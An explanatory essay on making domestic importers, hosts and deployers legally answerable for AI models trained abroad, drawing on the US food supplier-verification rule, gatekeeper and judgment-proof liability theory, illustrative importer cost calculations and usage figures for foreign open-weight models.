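# Importer liability for AI systems trained abroad

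## What would it mean to hold importers answerable for AI trained abroad?

Importer liability makes a domestic firm legally answerable for the safety of something a foreign company made. Governments use it for physical goods such as food. For artificial intelligence, it would apply when a company in one country trains a model, the program that produces an AI system's text, code or decisions, and people in another country use it. Their government cannot easily deal with the company that trained the model, so it would place legal duties on whichever domestic firm brings the model to market or runs it.

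The foreign developer is the organisation that trained the model. A deployer is a person or firm that runs an AI system or offers it to others. The importer is the domestic party that first brings the foreign product to the home market. The importer of a container of frozen shrimp is listed on the customs papers, but who counts as the importer of a model can be debatable, and sometimes there is no importer.

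Governments turn to the importer because they have trouble enforcing their rules against a developer abroad. Inspectors have powers of entry only in their own country, so a European official cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco and demand the test records unless the developer or the American government agrees. A court's judgment binds only a defendant over whom the court has jurisdiction, and a company with no offices, staff or sales in the country may be outside that jurisdiction. Even a valid judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets there.

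Extending the law to foreign developers does not close this gap by itself. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, explains that the European Union's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models even if they are based outside the EU, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those fines are a serious threat to a developer with large European sales, and Smith and colleagues thought it unlikely that the big multinationals would stay out of Europe for good to avoid the rules. A developer that posts its model online for free and earns nothing in Europe has far less to lose.

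A developer's own government has more power over it than importing governments do. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to the most powerful models of Anthropic, an American developer. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported a British MP's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost one of them. The US government could switch the models off for everybody, which no importing government could do.

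### Two ways to make an importer answer

Importer liability takes two forms. A verification duty requires the domestic firm to check its foreign supplier's safety practices and keep proof that it did, and a regulator enforces the duty whether or not anyone is harmed. The US Foreign Supplier Verification Program has imposed such a duty on food importers since 2017. Stand-in liability makes the domestic firm pay for harm caused by a foreign maker that the courts cannot reach. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let a court hold the deployer of an AI system liable "to the same extent" as the developer when the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer.

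Suppose a firm in Ohio sells clinics a program that writes instructions for patients going home, and the program runs on a model from a foreign developer. The firm has never asked how the developer tested the model and has no file on the subject. By the time an inspector asks for the file, the firm has already broken its verification duty, even though the program works well and no patient has an injury to sue over. Now suppose instead that the firm met its verification duty in full by obtaining the developer's test reports, running its own tests and keeping the results. Because of a defect that dates from its training, the model still tells a patient to take twice the correct dose, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Under stand-in liability, the firm pays the patient's damages as if it had trained the model itself.

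Under the Senate bill, stand-in liability puts a heavy burden on the domestic firm. The firm can leave the case only if the developer is a party to it, falls under the court's jurisdiction and can pay. It may seek repayment from the developer afterwards, but that claim will usually be worth little because it is against the same company the court could not reach. The patient must still prove what she would have had to prove against the developer, for instance that it took too little care over the model's design, and the best evidence of that is in the developer's files abroad. Stand-in liability gives her someone to collect from but doesn't help her get those files. A verification duty, if it works, would put at least some of them in the domestic firm's hands before anything goes wrong.

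### How a foreign model reaches its users

Both forms presuppose that somebody at home stands where the food importer stands. Whether anybody does depends on how the model arrives.

In the simplest case, the model runs on the developer's servers abroad, and people use it through an app or website, or a company's software sends it requests through a paid interface. A company that pays for such an interface is fairly similar to a food importer, because it knows its supplier, has a contract, and could refuse to buy without seeing safety records. When a consumer uses a foreign chatbot directly, there is no importer. The app store that lists the chatbot comes closest, but it never buys the model, and anyone with a browser can bypass the store.

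A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model. Cloud companies copy the files onto their own machines and sell access by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. The importer is then easy to identify, because the domestic host chose the model, put it on the market, has an address and knows its customers. This trade is small but growing. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of the AI-buying customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, paid for such platforms in July, up from 4.5% in January.

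A food importer can put pressure on its supplier by withholding payment, but a host that has copied a free model file often owes the developer nothing. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report on American use of Chinese models, notes that the companies that made the models are not the ones earning the money. A host that asks a laboratory in Hangzhou for its safety records therefore has little bargaining power.

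A company can also download the weights and run them on its own computers instead of using a host. It is then both importer and deployer, and is very hard to find. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and warn that a large deployment may appear as a single download if the company copies the file only once. A bank that runs a foreign model for thousands of staff can therefore leave the same download record as a student who tries it once, and there is no customs entry to distinguish them.

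Further along the supply chain, a domestic firm may train a foreign open-weight model further and sell a product built on it. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools that built on a Chinese open model. Like a soup manufacturer that imports its spices, such a firm chose the ingredient and sells the product under its own name, so a regulator would have an obvious company to hold answerable. Customers may not know where the model came from, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* raises the question of whether firms should have to tell them.

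Derivative models, which are made by altering an existing model, complicate importer liability because the chain can be long. A hobbyist may alter the foreign model and post the new version, and a firm may build its product on that. The hobbyist is then the first domestic party to handle the model, but it would make little sense to place a verification duty on a hobbyist. But few firms train models further. In the survey that 观察者网 describes, only 10% of AI developers did so in 2026, and 91% of those relied on outside partners to do it. A regulator might find that a fairly short list of specialist companies covers much of the commercial activity.

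The last case is an individual running a model on a laptop. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in November 2026 about doing this with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The user is the only party in this case who resembles a food importer. The U.S. Senate bill defines a deployer broadly enough to include a person who runs a system for personal use, so on its wording the user could be held liable in Alibaba's place. A duty on a repository such as Hugging Face would cover many downloads but not all, since Lambert and Brand note that open models also travel through other sites, such as ModelScope. They also find that models with fewer than ten billion parameters, many of them small enough for an ordinary computer, make up about three quarters of downloads.

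### How much foreign AI is in use

The importance of these routes varies by country. For the United States, the foreign models that matter are Chinese and mostly open-weight. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The download totals exaggerate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but research use shows a similar pattern. Among scientific papers that used a single family of models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 60.5% of open-weight use to Chinese families, with Qwen alone close to half.

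Business use is harder to measure, because the most striking figures are shares of narrow categories. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American decision-makers in September 2026. Chinese models accounted for 89% of their companies' spending on open models. But 凤凰网 adds that open models account for only 4% of American firms' spending on models, so Chinese models receive less than 4% of the total.

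Spending understates use, however, because open models are cheap. 观察者网 reports average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and says open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. That share makes sense as a share of tokens, since at those prices 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending. If Chinese models cost about the same as other open models, they handle roughly a sixth of the tokens in American firms.

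Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, are much higher. CNBC's analysis, which Park summarised for Forkast, found that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of enterprise tokens there every week since early February 2026, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. People who go to a marketplace are already comparing prices, so OpenRouter is a poor guide to the average company, though a better one to the direction of change. Some well-known companies have switched. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for all its engineers in 2026 and cut its AI spending by nearly half.

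Everywhere else, the foreign developer is usually American. Another RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), estimated visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. The American services drew about 93% of the world's nearly 8.2 billion visits in August 2025. Ermut's *LLM Market Share*, an analyst's page updated in October 2026, still puts their share at 90 to 95%. Neither count includes models that people download and run themselves, which is how Chinese models mostly spread. Conversable Economist (2026) says the RAND researchers acknowledge this limitation.

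Germany has the best surveys of how much firms depend on foreign technology. Fuest, Hennrich and Wohlrabe of the ifo Institute surveyed 5,600 companies in July 2026 and found that 88% use American cloud services, software or AI, while 31% depend on them strongly (reported in Kiara 2026). Those figures do not separate AI from the other services, but ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty* does. In its survey of about 1,100 firms in September 2025, more than a third of companies in the information economy and about a quarter of manufacturers felt highly reliant on non-European providers of generative AI, six percentage points more than a year before. Daniel Erdsiek, who directed the study, cautions that small firms may be just as dependent as large ones without noticing, because the dependence runs through one of their other suppliers. Such firms would find a verification duty hard to meet, since they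 cannot check suppliers they do not know they have.

Governments may know no more than the firms do. *Audit your AI stack before Washington does it for you* (B2B News, 2026), a New Zealand trade article, points out that the country has no public assessment of how many of its businesses depend on AI services hosted in the United States.

Every country that uses foreign AI therefore has some form of this problem, but the form varies. An American regulator would mostly deal with hosts, companies that run downloaded weights, and makers of derivative products, none of whom necessarily has a contract with the developer. A German regulator would mostly deal with paying customers of a few very large American companies, who have contracts but little power to change the terms. It would also have some of the American regulator's difficulties. For example, Fortune reported in July 2026 that Siemens was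 experimenting with moving daily operations to Chinese models.

### Why food is the comparison

Food regulators faced this problem first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees about 80% of the American food supply, a substantial part of which comes from farms and factories abroad. Inspectors at the port can't see salmonella in pepper or lead in cinnamon, and testing every shipment is impractical. The FDA's authority over a foreign factory depends largely on its power to refuse the factory's goods, but it has the ordinary powers of a domestic regulator over the American company that buys them.

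A model's dangers are at least as well hidden as those in imported food. Nobody can read a model's weights and see that it will give a dangerous dose in one conversation out of a hundred thousand. The comparison is weaker on the number of suppliers. Lambert and Brand list only thirteen Chinese organisations among the main makers of open models, whereas food importers buy from a great many farms and plants. It is closer for derivative models, which thousands of people can make and post. Food is a more useful comparison than other imports because the American rule has been in force since 2017, long enough for inspectors to have found out how many importers actually do the checking.

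## Why put the duty on the importer and not on the maker?

Lawmakers usually place a safety duty on whoever can do the most about the danger. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI's primer on the parties in the AI industry from chip makers to end users, gives as one of its two main principles that a rule works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. If a defect arose in training, that party is the developer, which chose the training data, holds the test results and can retrain the model. Advocates of importer liability can accept all of this.

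*Keeping Imports Safe* (Bamberger and Guzman, 2008) argues that the law holds importers of physical goods responsible "mostly by default", because they are sometimes the only people in the supply chain whom an American court or agency can punish. The paper followed recalls of almost 40 million Chinese-made toys and other children's items in a single year. It concedes that importers may not deserve the blame for unsafe goods and are not ideally suited to making them safer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes holding Chinese manufacturers and exporters accountable as difficult, if not virtually impossible, in *Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods* (2024).

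### What a regulator loses at the border

Bamberger and Guzman divide safety regulation into two "levers". With the outcome lever, a government regulates the finished product by testing samples, ordering recalls, fining sellers and letting injured people sue. With the production lever, it supervises how the product is made, for example by putting inspectors in meat plants. Governments add the production lever when checking the finished product reveals too little. Medicines are the standard case, and Bamberger and Guzman use the example of heparin, a blood thinner. Nineteen patients died after a contaminated Chinese ingredient got into heparin sold by the American company Baxter. Routine tests had detected a heparin-like substance but had not identified it as counterfeit.

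The dangers of AI models are as well hidden as those of medicines, so a regulator would like to know how the developer trained and tested the models. But it mostly can't regulate production abroad, and regulating outcomes works less well there. It is therefore worst off with products that it can't judge from the outside. Bamberger and Guzman look for substitutes. Foreign governments or private certifiers could supervise production, but both take years to build up where they don't already exist. The remaining option is to put the duty on the domestic firms that trade with the maker.

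### Gatekeepers and defendants who cannot pay

Legal scholars call a party in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither committed the misconduct nor gained most from it, but might have been able to prevent it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases. An accountant can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign off the company's books, even with no power over the company.

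Gatekeeper liability makes sense only where punishing the wrongdoer directly does not work well enough, and where the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it by withholding help. AI importers clearly meet the first condition when the developer is out of reach. Whether they can stop the misconduct depends on the developer's other options. If one cloud company refuses to host a risky open-weight model, a competitor can host the same file the next day. This is a reason to put the duty on all importers, since a firm that checks voluntarily loses business to firms that don't.

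American regulators have long assumed that importers can influence their suppliers. In a 1976 policy on imported goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees toys and household products, reasoned that an importer "can indirectly control product design and production" by influencing the maker and monitoring its goods. That is plausible for a toy company that orders a million wooden trains, but much less so for a firm that is one of an AI developer's many thousands of customers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how regulators in several industries now expect large companies to reserve the right to inspect their business partners in their contracts, and to pressure or punish partners that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version would give private firms power without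 accountability. An example would be a few cloud companies deciding which foreign models a whole country may use.

The other strand of the theory concerns people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) studied them in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either takes everything they have. Such a person takes too little care and also engages in too much risky activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, because it can lose at most $100 million. A developer abroad can be very rich and still be in the utility's position, because only the assets a foreign court can seize affect its incentives.

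One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to other parties that have some relationship with the one causing the harm, as employers already answer for their employees. He argues that this reduces risk to the extent that those parties have assets of their own at stake and can control what the injurer does. A start-up that sells a chatbot built on a large company's model has few assets and no control over that company.

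### Heavier penalties for imports

Bamberger and Guzman propose to fine importers more heavily than domestic producers when their goods turn out to be unsafe. They call the difference corrective because it makes up for missing supervision. Domestic drug factories already face on-site inspections, which foreign ones mostly escape. Importers would owe the fine regardless of what they knew or how careful they had been. If ignorance were an excuse, they could protect themselves by not asking questions.

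An importer facing such fines would in effect become a regulator of its supplier. It could inspect the factory, specify the ingredients, test the goods before shipping, write safety terms into a contract that an arbitrator will enforce, or buy the supplier outright. It could also avoid firms that close after a scandal and reopen under another name. Bamberger and Guzman think traders are much better placed than officials to recognise these firms. An importer that cannot make a profit after these costs will drop the product. Bamberger and Guzman count that as a success, because it means the goods would have done more harm than they were worth.

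American regulators had asked some firms to monitor their foreign partners, with disappointing results. A large Californian company sold ginger of unknown origin that contained a banned pesticide, and Baxter did not know where its heparin ingredient came from. The proposal to put the duty on importers responded to this poor record by threatening them with heavier penalties.

The proposal has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Bamberger and Guzman propose penalties only for bad outcomes, because they argue that an American regulator can observe the product but not the foreign factory. They do not consider that the regulator can also inspect the importer's files, which a verification duty relies on. They also assume that the penalty equals the full social cost of the harm, but a firm can pay that only if the cost is less than the firm is worth. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024)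 point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that damages give even the big AI developers no reason to guard against harms larger than their capitalisation. This problem is worse for most importers, which are far smaller than the developers they buy from.

### The importer's calculation

The theory comes down to a comparison that an importer could make on one sheet of paper. Let c be the yearly cost of checking a foreign model properly. Without checking, the chance that the model causes a disaster in the year is p₀, and with checking it is p₁. The disaster does harm H, the importer has assets A, and q is the chance that a court makes it pay. The regulator has a chance r of discovering that the checks are missing, in which case the importer loses trade worth V. Checking pays if

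c < q(p₀ − p₁) · min(H, A) + rV

The first term on the right is the incentive from stand-in liability. It contains min(H, A), the smaller of the harm and the importer's assets, because of Shavell's point that nobody can lose more than they have. The second term is the incentive from a verification duty.

In an illustrative case, a disaster would cost $500 million and the importer has $20 million. Checking the system costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%. This avoids $3 million of expected harm, so the check is worthwhile for society. But a court would make the importer pay only half the time, and the importer can lose at most $20 million, so checking reduces its expected liability by only $60,000 (0.5 × 0.6% × $20 million). Liability alone will not make it check. If there is also a 3% chance that an inspector finds the checks missing and stops $5 million of trade,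 checking avoids another $150,000 in expected losses. The total benefit to the importer is then $210,000, which is more than the check costs, so it checks.

Small changes in the figures reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Incentive from damages | Incentive from inspection | Total | Does the importer spend $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 | Yes |
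| Inspectors catch 1%, not 3% | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 | No |
| Importer has $500m, not $20m | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | $1,650,000 | Yes |
| Checking cuts the risk only to 0.9% | $10,000 | $150,000 | $160,000 | No |

Liability alone is enough to make a rich importer check a system. Whether a small importer checks depends almost entirely on r, so the frequency of inspections matters more for small importers than the size of the damages.

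The importer's incentive to check also depends on the legal standard. The formula assumes that an importer is liable even if it has checked the model. If courts instead excused any importer that had done its checks, checking would remove all of the liability rather than 60% of it, and the first term would rise from $60,000 to $100,000. Shavell found more generally that a negligence rule, under which careful people owe nothing, gives poor defendants a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But under that rule, a patient injured by a model that the importer had checked gets nothing from the importer. I don't see a formula that removes this conflict between the two forms of importer liability.

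A more serious problem is fake checking. Suppose the importer can put together an impressive-looking file for $20,000 without learning anything about the model. If inspectors read only the file, the importer still gets the full $150,000 of protection from inspection. It comes out $130,000 ahead, compared with $10,000 for honest checking, so it will choose the fake file. A verification duty improves safety only if inspectors can tell good evidence from bad, or if the importer would lose enough in a disaster to want honest checks anyway.

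Checking also doesn't settle whether the firm should import the model at all. Even after a proper check, the expected harm in the example is 0.4% of $500 million, or $2 million a year. An importer that earns $1 million a year from the model will keep importing it, because its expected damages are only $40,000. Shavell noted that under safety regulation in general, firms that follow the rules still do too much of the risky activity because they do not pay for the harm that remains.

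Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If the law made the importer insure the full $500 million, an insurer would charge roughly $2.5 million a year for an unchecked model and $1 million for a checked one. The importer would then check the model, and the importer earning $1 million would give it up, as it should. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer that can't tell a real check from a fake one charges everyone the same, so the importer loses even its $60,000 incentive to be careful. Requiring importers to hold large assets instead would shut out some firms that could afford to pay for the expected harm.

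### Can the importer find anything out?

The table's last row shows what happens when checking reveals little, which many people think is the normal case in AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Its findings describe deployers as having "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" harms that come from the underlying model, while developers have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results. The bill therefore treats the developer as the manufacturer, and voids any contract under which a customer agrees to cover the developer's liability. A developer avoids liability only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and thereby caused the harm, and routine further training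 doesn't count as a substantial alteration.

The bill does leave some liability with other firms. Distributors, including companies that host models, and deployers share full liability for a defective model to the extent that their own acts or omissions were a direct legal cause of the harm. A victim could argue that skipping the safety checks was such an omission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* places more of the liability on the developer. The developer is liable regardless of fault for disasters such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage, while independent deployers, hosts and resellers are exempt from liability under the Act. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

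This division makes sense when the developer is American but works badly when the developer is foreign. Suppose a company in Hangzhou releases a model, an American cloud company hosts it, and a hundred people in Ohio die because of it. The bill applies because the victims live in the state. It creates a very strong claim against the Hangzhou company, but the claimants cannot collect from that company, and the cloud company, which could pay, is exempt. The cloud company might still be liable under other law, because the bill preserves ordinary claims such as negligence. A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the domestic firm liable only when the developer is out of reach, as the Senate's AI LEAD Act would.

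That reply does not refute the Institute's factual point. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) supports it, describing developers' testing and governance as so opaque that outsiders struggle to verify safety claims or assign liability. If an importer can learn nothing, p₁ equals p₀, and the duty just adds $200,000 to the price of AI. But when the possible harm is large, even a slightly informative check can be worthwhile. On the illustrative figures, its benefit to society exceeds its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to below 0.96%. The duty also gives importers, as paying customers, a reason to demand documents they now have little reason to ask for, and to go elsewhere if the developer refuses, so they need not discover everything through their own tests.

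### How the developer responds

The calculation so far assumes that the developer's behaviour is fixed, but the duty is meant to change it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) drop that assumption in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and get an uncomfortable result.

They treat a product's safety as a single number. The developer moves first and brings it to a level β₀. A downstream firm, which adapts the model for a particular market, then raises it to β₁. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so the last bit is the most expensive. Safer products earn more, and the firms share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the developer. With the cost and revenue constants set to 1, the profits are

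developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
downstream firm: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or for both, and the firms always comply. Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose the developer and the downstream firm split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50, and each earns about 0.19. Now the regulator requires only the downstream firm to deliver at least 0.49. That firm must meet the minimum even without the developer's help, and it can still make a tiny profit by doing all the work, so the developer adds nothing. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, the downstream firm's falls almost to zero, and safety ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. On these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect, and the worst of them reduces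 safety by a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the downstream firm backfires in this way whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. They also numerically solved nearly 50,000 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect under three ways of bargaining over the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

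The effect disappears if the minimum is at least as high as the safety the firms would have chosen anyway. Regulating both firms also helps. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both would have liked to promise each other this much effort, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise that wasn't binding, as the rule makes it.

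In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Laufer compares a downstream-only rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who could then relax their own quality controls. The Institute for Law & AI's principle is roughly to ask which single party is best placed to prevent harm, and Laufer thinks that is a mistake. He also says that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or something else.

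How much of this applies to importer liability depends on what the importer has to show. A duty to make the final product safe by any means is the restaurant rule, which encourages the developer to leave the work to others. If the importer must instead verify that the developer meets a standard, it cannot satisfy the duty by making up for the developer's carelessness. This duty works like a minimum standard for the developer, enforced by the importer's refusal to buy, so it is closer to the case in which regulating both firms helps. That assumes importers do refuse and can see what the developer did, which is easy to assume in a mathematical model but difficult in practice.

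The model also gives a partial answer to the Future of Life Institute. Suppose the downstream firm is so bad at safety that every improvement costs it ten times as much as in the example above. Without regulation, the developer still adds 0.25 and the product reaches only 0.275. If the regulator demands 0.5 from the downstream firm alone, that firm would rather quit than do the work itself, so the developer has to raise its own contribution to 0.34 to keep it in business. Regulating an importer that is bad at safety can therefore push the burden back to the developer, provided that the standard is demanding and the developer needs the importer's sales.

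A developer that gives its weights away does not need the hosts that run its AI model. In the formal model, its share δ is then zero, and it adds no safety with or without regulation. Real developers have other reasons to take care, such as their reputation and the customers of their own paid services. But a developer loses little if a host drops its free AI model, so most of the safety that a duty on hosts could add would have to come from the hosts testing the AI model, filtering its answers or choosing a different one.

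## How does the US food rule make importers verify foreign suppliers?

The US requirement that food importers verify their foreign suppliers arose in good part from contamination with melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Laboratories commonly estimate the protein in a food from its nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so adding it to a poor product raises the protein reading. In early 2007, melamine in Chinese wheat gluten poisoned American pets. *See Spot Eat, See Spot Die* (Paulman, 2008) describes a recall of more than two hundred brands of pet food, the largest in the country's history. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Agricultural Imports from China* cites a survey that counted 235 dead cats and 112 dead dogs. In 2008, melamine turned up in Chinese infant formula. Investigators believed that milk dealers had watered down their milk and added the chemical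 to hide the dilution. About 54,000 children fell ill and four babies died.

Very little of the tainted milk reached the United States, and the Congressional Research Service reported no known American illnesses. But Congress was already holding hearings on whether the country's import checks were good enough. At the ports, the FDA relied on notices from importers and reviews of documents. It could refuse any food that appeared unsafe, but a port officer had no particular reason to test gluten for melamine, a chemical used to make kitchen countertops.

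Melamine was one of several reasons Congress acted. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Food Safety Gets a Chance*, a post written as the law passed, also blames Salmonella in eggs, peanuts, tomatoes and spinach. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Safety*, written in April 2010 while the bills were pending, discusses melamine alongside outbreaks from peanut products and spinach. The peanuts and spinach came from American producers, so melamine probably had the most influence on the law's import provisions. Congress passed the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010, and President Obama signed it on 4 January 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Food Safety* (2026) that the Act moved the FDA from reacting to outbreaks towards preventing them.

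Section 301 of the Act requires importers to verify their foreign suppliers and leaves the details to the FDA. The agency proposed a rule in 2013, revised it in 2014 after more than 300 public submissions, and issued the final version in November 2015. The first importers had to comply from 30 May 2017.

### A standard that already existed

The FDA's *Foreign Supplier Verification Programs for Importers of Food for Humans and Animals* (2015) requires importers to obtain adequate assurances that their suppliers' processes protect the public at least as well as the American rules for food factories and produce farms, that the food is unadulterated, and that its label declares any major allergens. The rule itself sets no requirements for how anyone makes food, and a supplier can use different methods from an American factory if they protect people equally well.

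The factory and farm rules are public and fairly detailed. A factory has to analyse its hazards, write a food safety plan and put controls in place. A farm has to meet standards for water, manure, equipment and workers' hygiene. An importer can therefore compare its supplier's practices with a published text, and an FDA inspector can check the importer's work against the same text. A legislature that wanted AI importers to verify foreign developers would need similar published standards.

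The same rules apply directly to foreign factories and to produce grown abroad for the American market, as GAO notes. The importer's duty gives the FDA a second firm to hold responsible. In Laufer's model, regulating both firms also avoided the backfiring effect. The FDA claimed no separate health benefit for the importer rule. It credited the prevented illnesses to the factory and farm rules, because the importer rule works by getting more suppliers to obey them. It estimated that the importer rule would cost about $435 million a year.

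### Who has the duty

WanaBana USA, of Jacksonville, Florida, imported pouches of apple and cinnamon purée from Austrofood, a manufacturer in Ecuador. A recall began in October 2023 after North Carolina officials found very high levels of lead in the pouches. The FDA later inspected the importer's records and reported its findings in a warning letter, *WANABANA USA LLC* (2024), which shows how the rule applies to a real product.

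The importer is the "U.S. owner or consignee", meaning the person in the United States who, when the food arrives, owns it, has bought it or has agreed in writing to buy it. If there is no such person, the food can't enter unless the foreign owner appoints an American agent, who signs a statement agreeing to act as the importer. The rule therefore ensures that someone in the United States is responsible for the food, whereas nobody there is responsible when a consumer uses a foreign chatbot directly.

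The shop that sells the food is often not the importer. Inspectors bought some of the contaminated pouches at Dollar Tree, a discount chain, but the FDA addressed its letter to WanaBana. According to FDA answers reproduced by the Association of Food Industries, a trade body, a retailer that orders from an American distributor is not the importer if the distributor chooses the foreign supplier and buys from it directly.

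The foreign supplier is the establishment that made, processed or grew the food before export. Minor later work such as adding a label doesn't count. The purée's foreign supplier was Austrofood, not the orchard or the company that ground the cinnamon. But the importer must also consider who controls each hazard, so if Austrofood relied on its cinnamon supplier to keep lead out, the importer's checks would have to extend to that supplier.

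According to the FDA's *Final Rule on Foreign Supplier Verification Programs (FSVP) Key Requirements*, an importer needs a separate programme for each combination of food and supplier, so an importer that buys one food from several suppliers needs a programme for each of them. A "qualified individual" has to develop the programme and carry out its tasks. This is someone with suitable education, training or experience who can read the language of the records. The importer can hire an outside consultant for this but remains responsible for the result.

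### Finding the hazards

The importer begins with a written hazard analysis for each type of food. It identifies known or reasonably foreseeable biological, chemical and physical hazards, such as bacteria, pesticide residues or broken glass. For each hazard, it assesses how likely the hazard would be without controls and how badly it could hurt someone. The analysis must consider the recipe, the raw materials, the factory, transport and the people who will eat the food. It must also cover substances that somebody might add for economic gain, as in the melamine fraud.

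An importer may use a hazard analysis done by someone else, including the supplier, as long as the importer reviews and documents it. If the analysis finds no hazard that needs a control, the importer can usually skip evaluating and verifying the supplier, so the amount of later checking depends on how thorough the analysis is.

WanaBana's September 2021 analysis did not include lead or other heavy metals. As a result, the company did not consider lead when it evaluated Austrofood or chose its checks. The analysis also listed the intended consumers as people over twelve months old, while the FDA describes the pouches as intended for infants from six months. WanaBana added heavy metals to the analysis in January 2024, after the recall.

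The FDA deliberately limited the duty to known or reasonably foreseeable hazards, although food law forbids unsafe food more broadly. An importer of gluten in 2006 could have argued that nobody expected to find melamine in it. A similar limit for AI could exclude many hazards, because users and researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

### Approving the supplier and checking on it

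Next, the importer evaluates the supplier's safety procedures, past test and audit results, any FDA warning letters or import alerts, and how quickly the supplier has corrected earlier problems. Someone other than the supplier may do this evaluation, but the importer must review it and make the approval decision itself. The importer may then buy only from suppliers it has approved, though it may temporarily buy from others if it has the food adequately checked before importing it.

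The importer then chooses one or more ways of verifying that the supplier controls the hazards. It has to do this before the first import and repeat it periodically. The rule allows four kinds of check:

| Check | What the importer needs on file |
|---|---|
| On-site audit of the supplier | The audit procedures, dates and conclusions, any corrections, and proof that a qualified auditor did it |
| Sampling and testing of the food | The lot, number of samples, test method, dates, results and laboratory |
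| Review of the supplier's safety records | The date, the kind of records, the conclusions and any corrections |
| Another suitable measure | What it was, when it took place and what it found |

When the supplier controls a hazard that could seriously injure or kill people, the default is an on-site audit before the first import and at least once a year after that. The importer can choose another check, or less frequent audits, if it explains in writing why this gives adequate assurance. Importers could use this exception fairly often. For its main cost estimate, the FDA assumed that only 63% of the importers who would have needed an audit under a stricter version of the rule would do one.

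An importer can use an audit that another company commissioned, or a recent FDA inspection instead of an audit. The people who do the checking can't have a financial conflict of interest that influences the results, and their pay can't depend on what they find. The supplier can sample and test the food for the importer, but it can't audit itself or review its own records.

WanaBana had chosen a third-party audit and a review of Austrofood's records. It had an audit report from October 2021, but the FDA said it should also have had one from 2022 before importing the purée in February 2023. For its records review, it had a quality certificate that put lead in Austrofood's cinnamon powder at under 2 parts per million. The certificate gave neither the test method nor the date.

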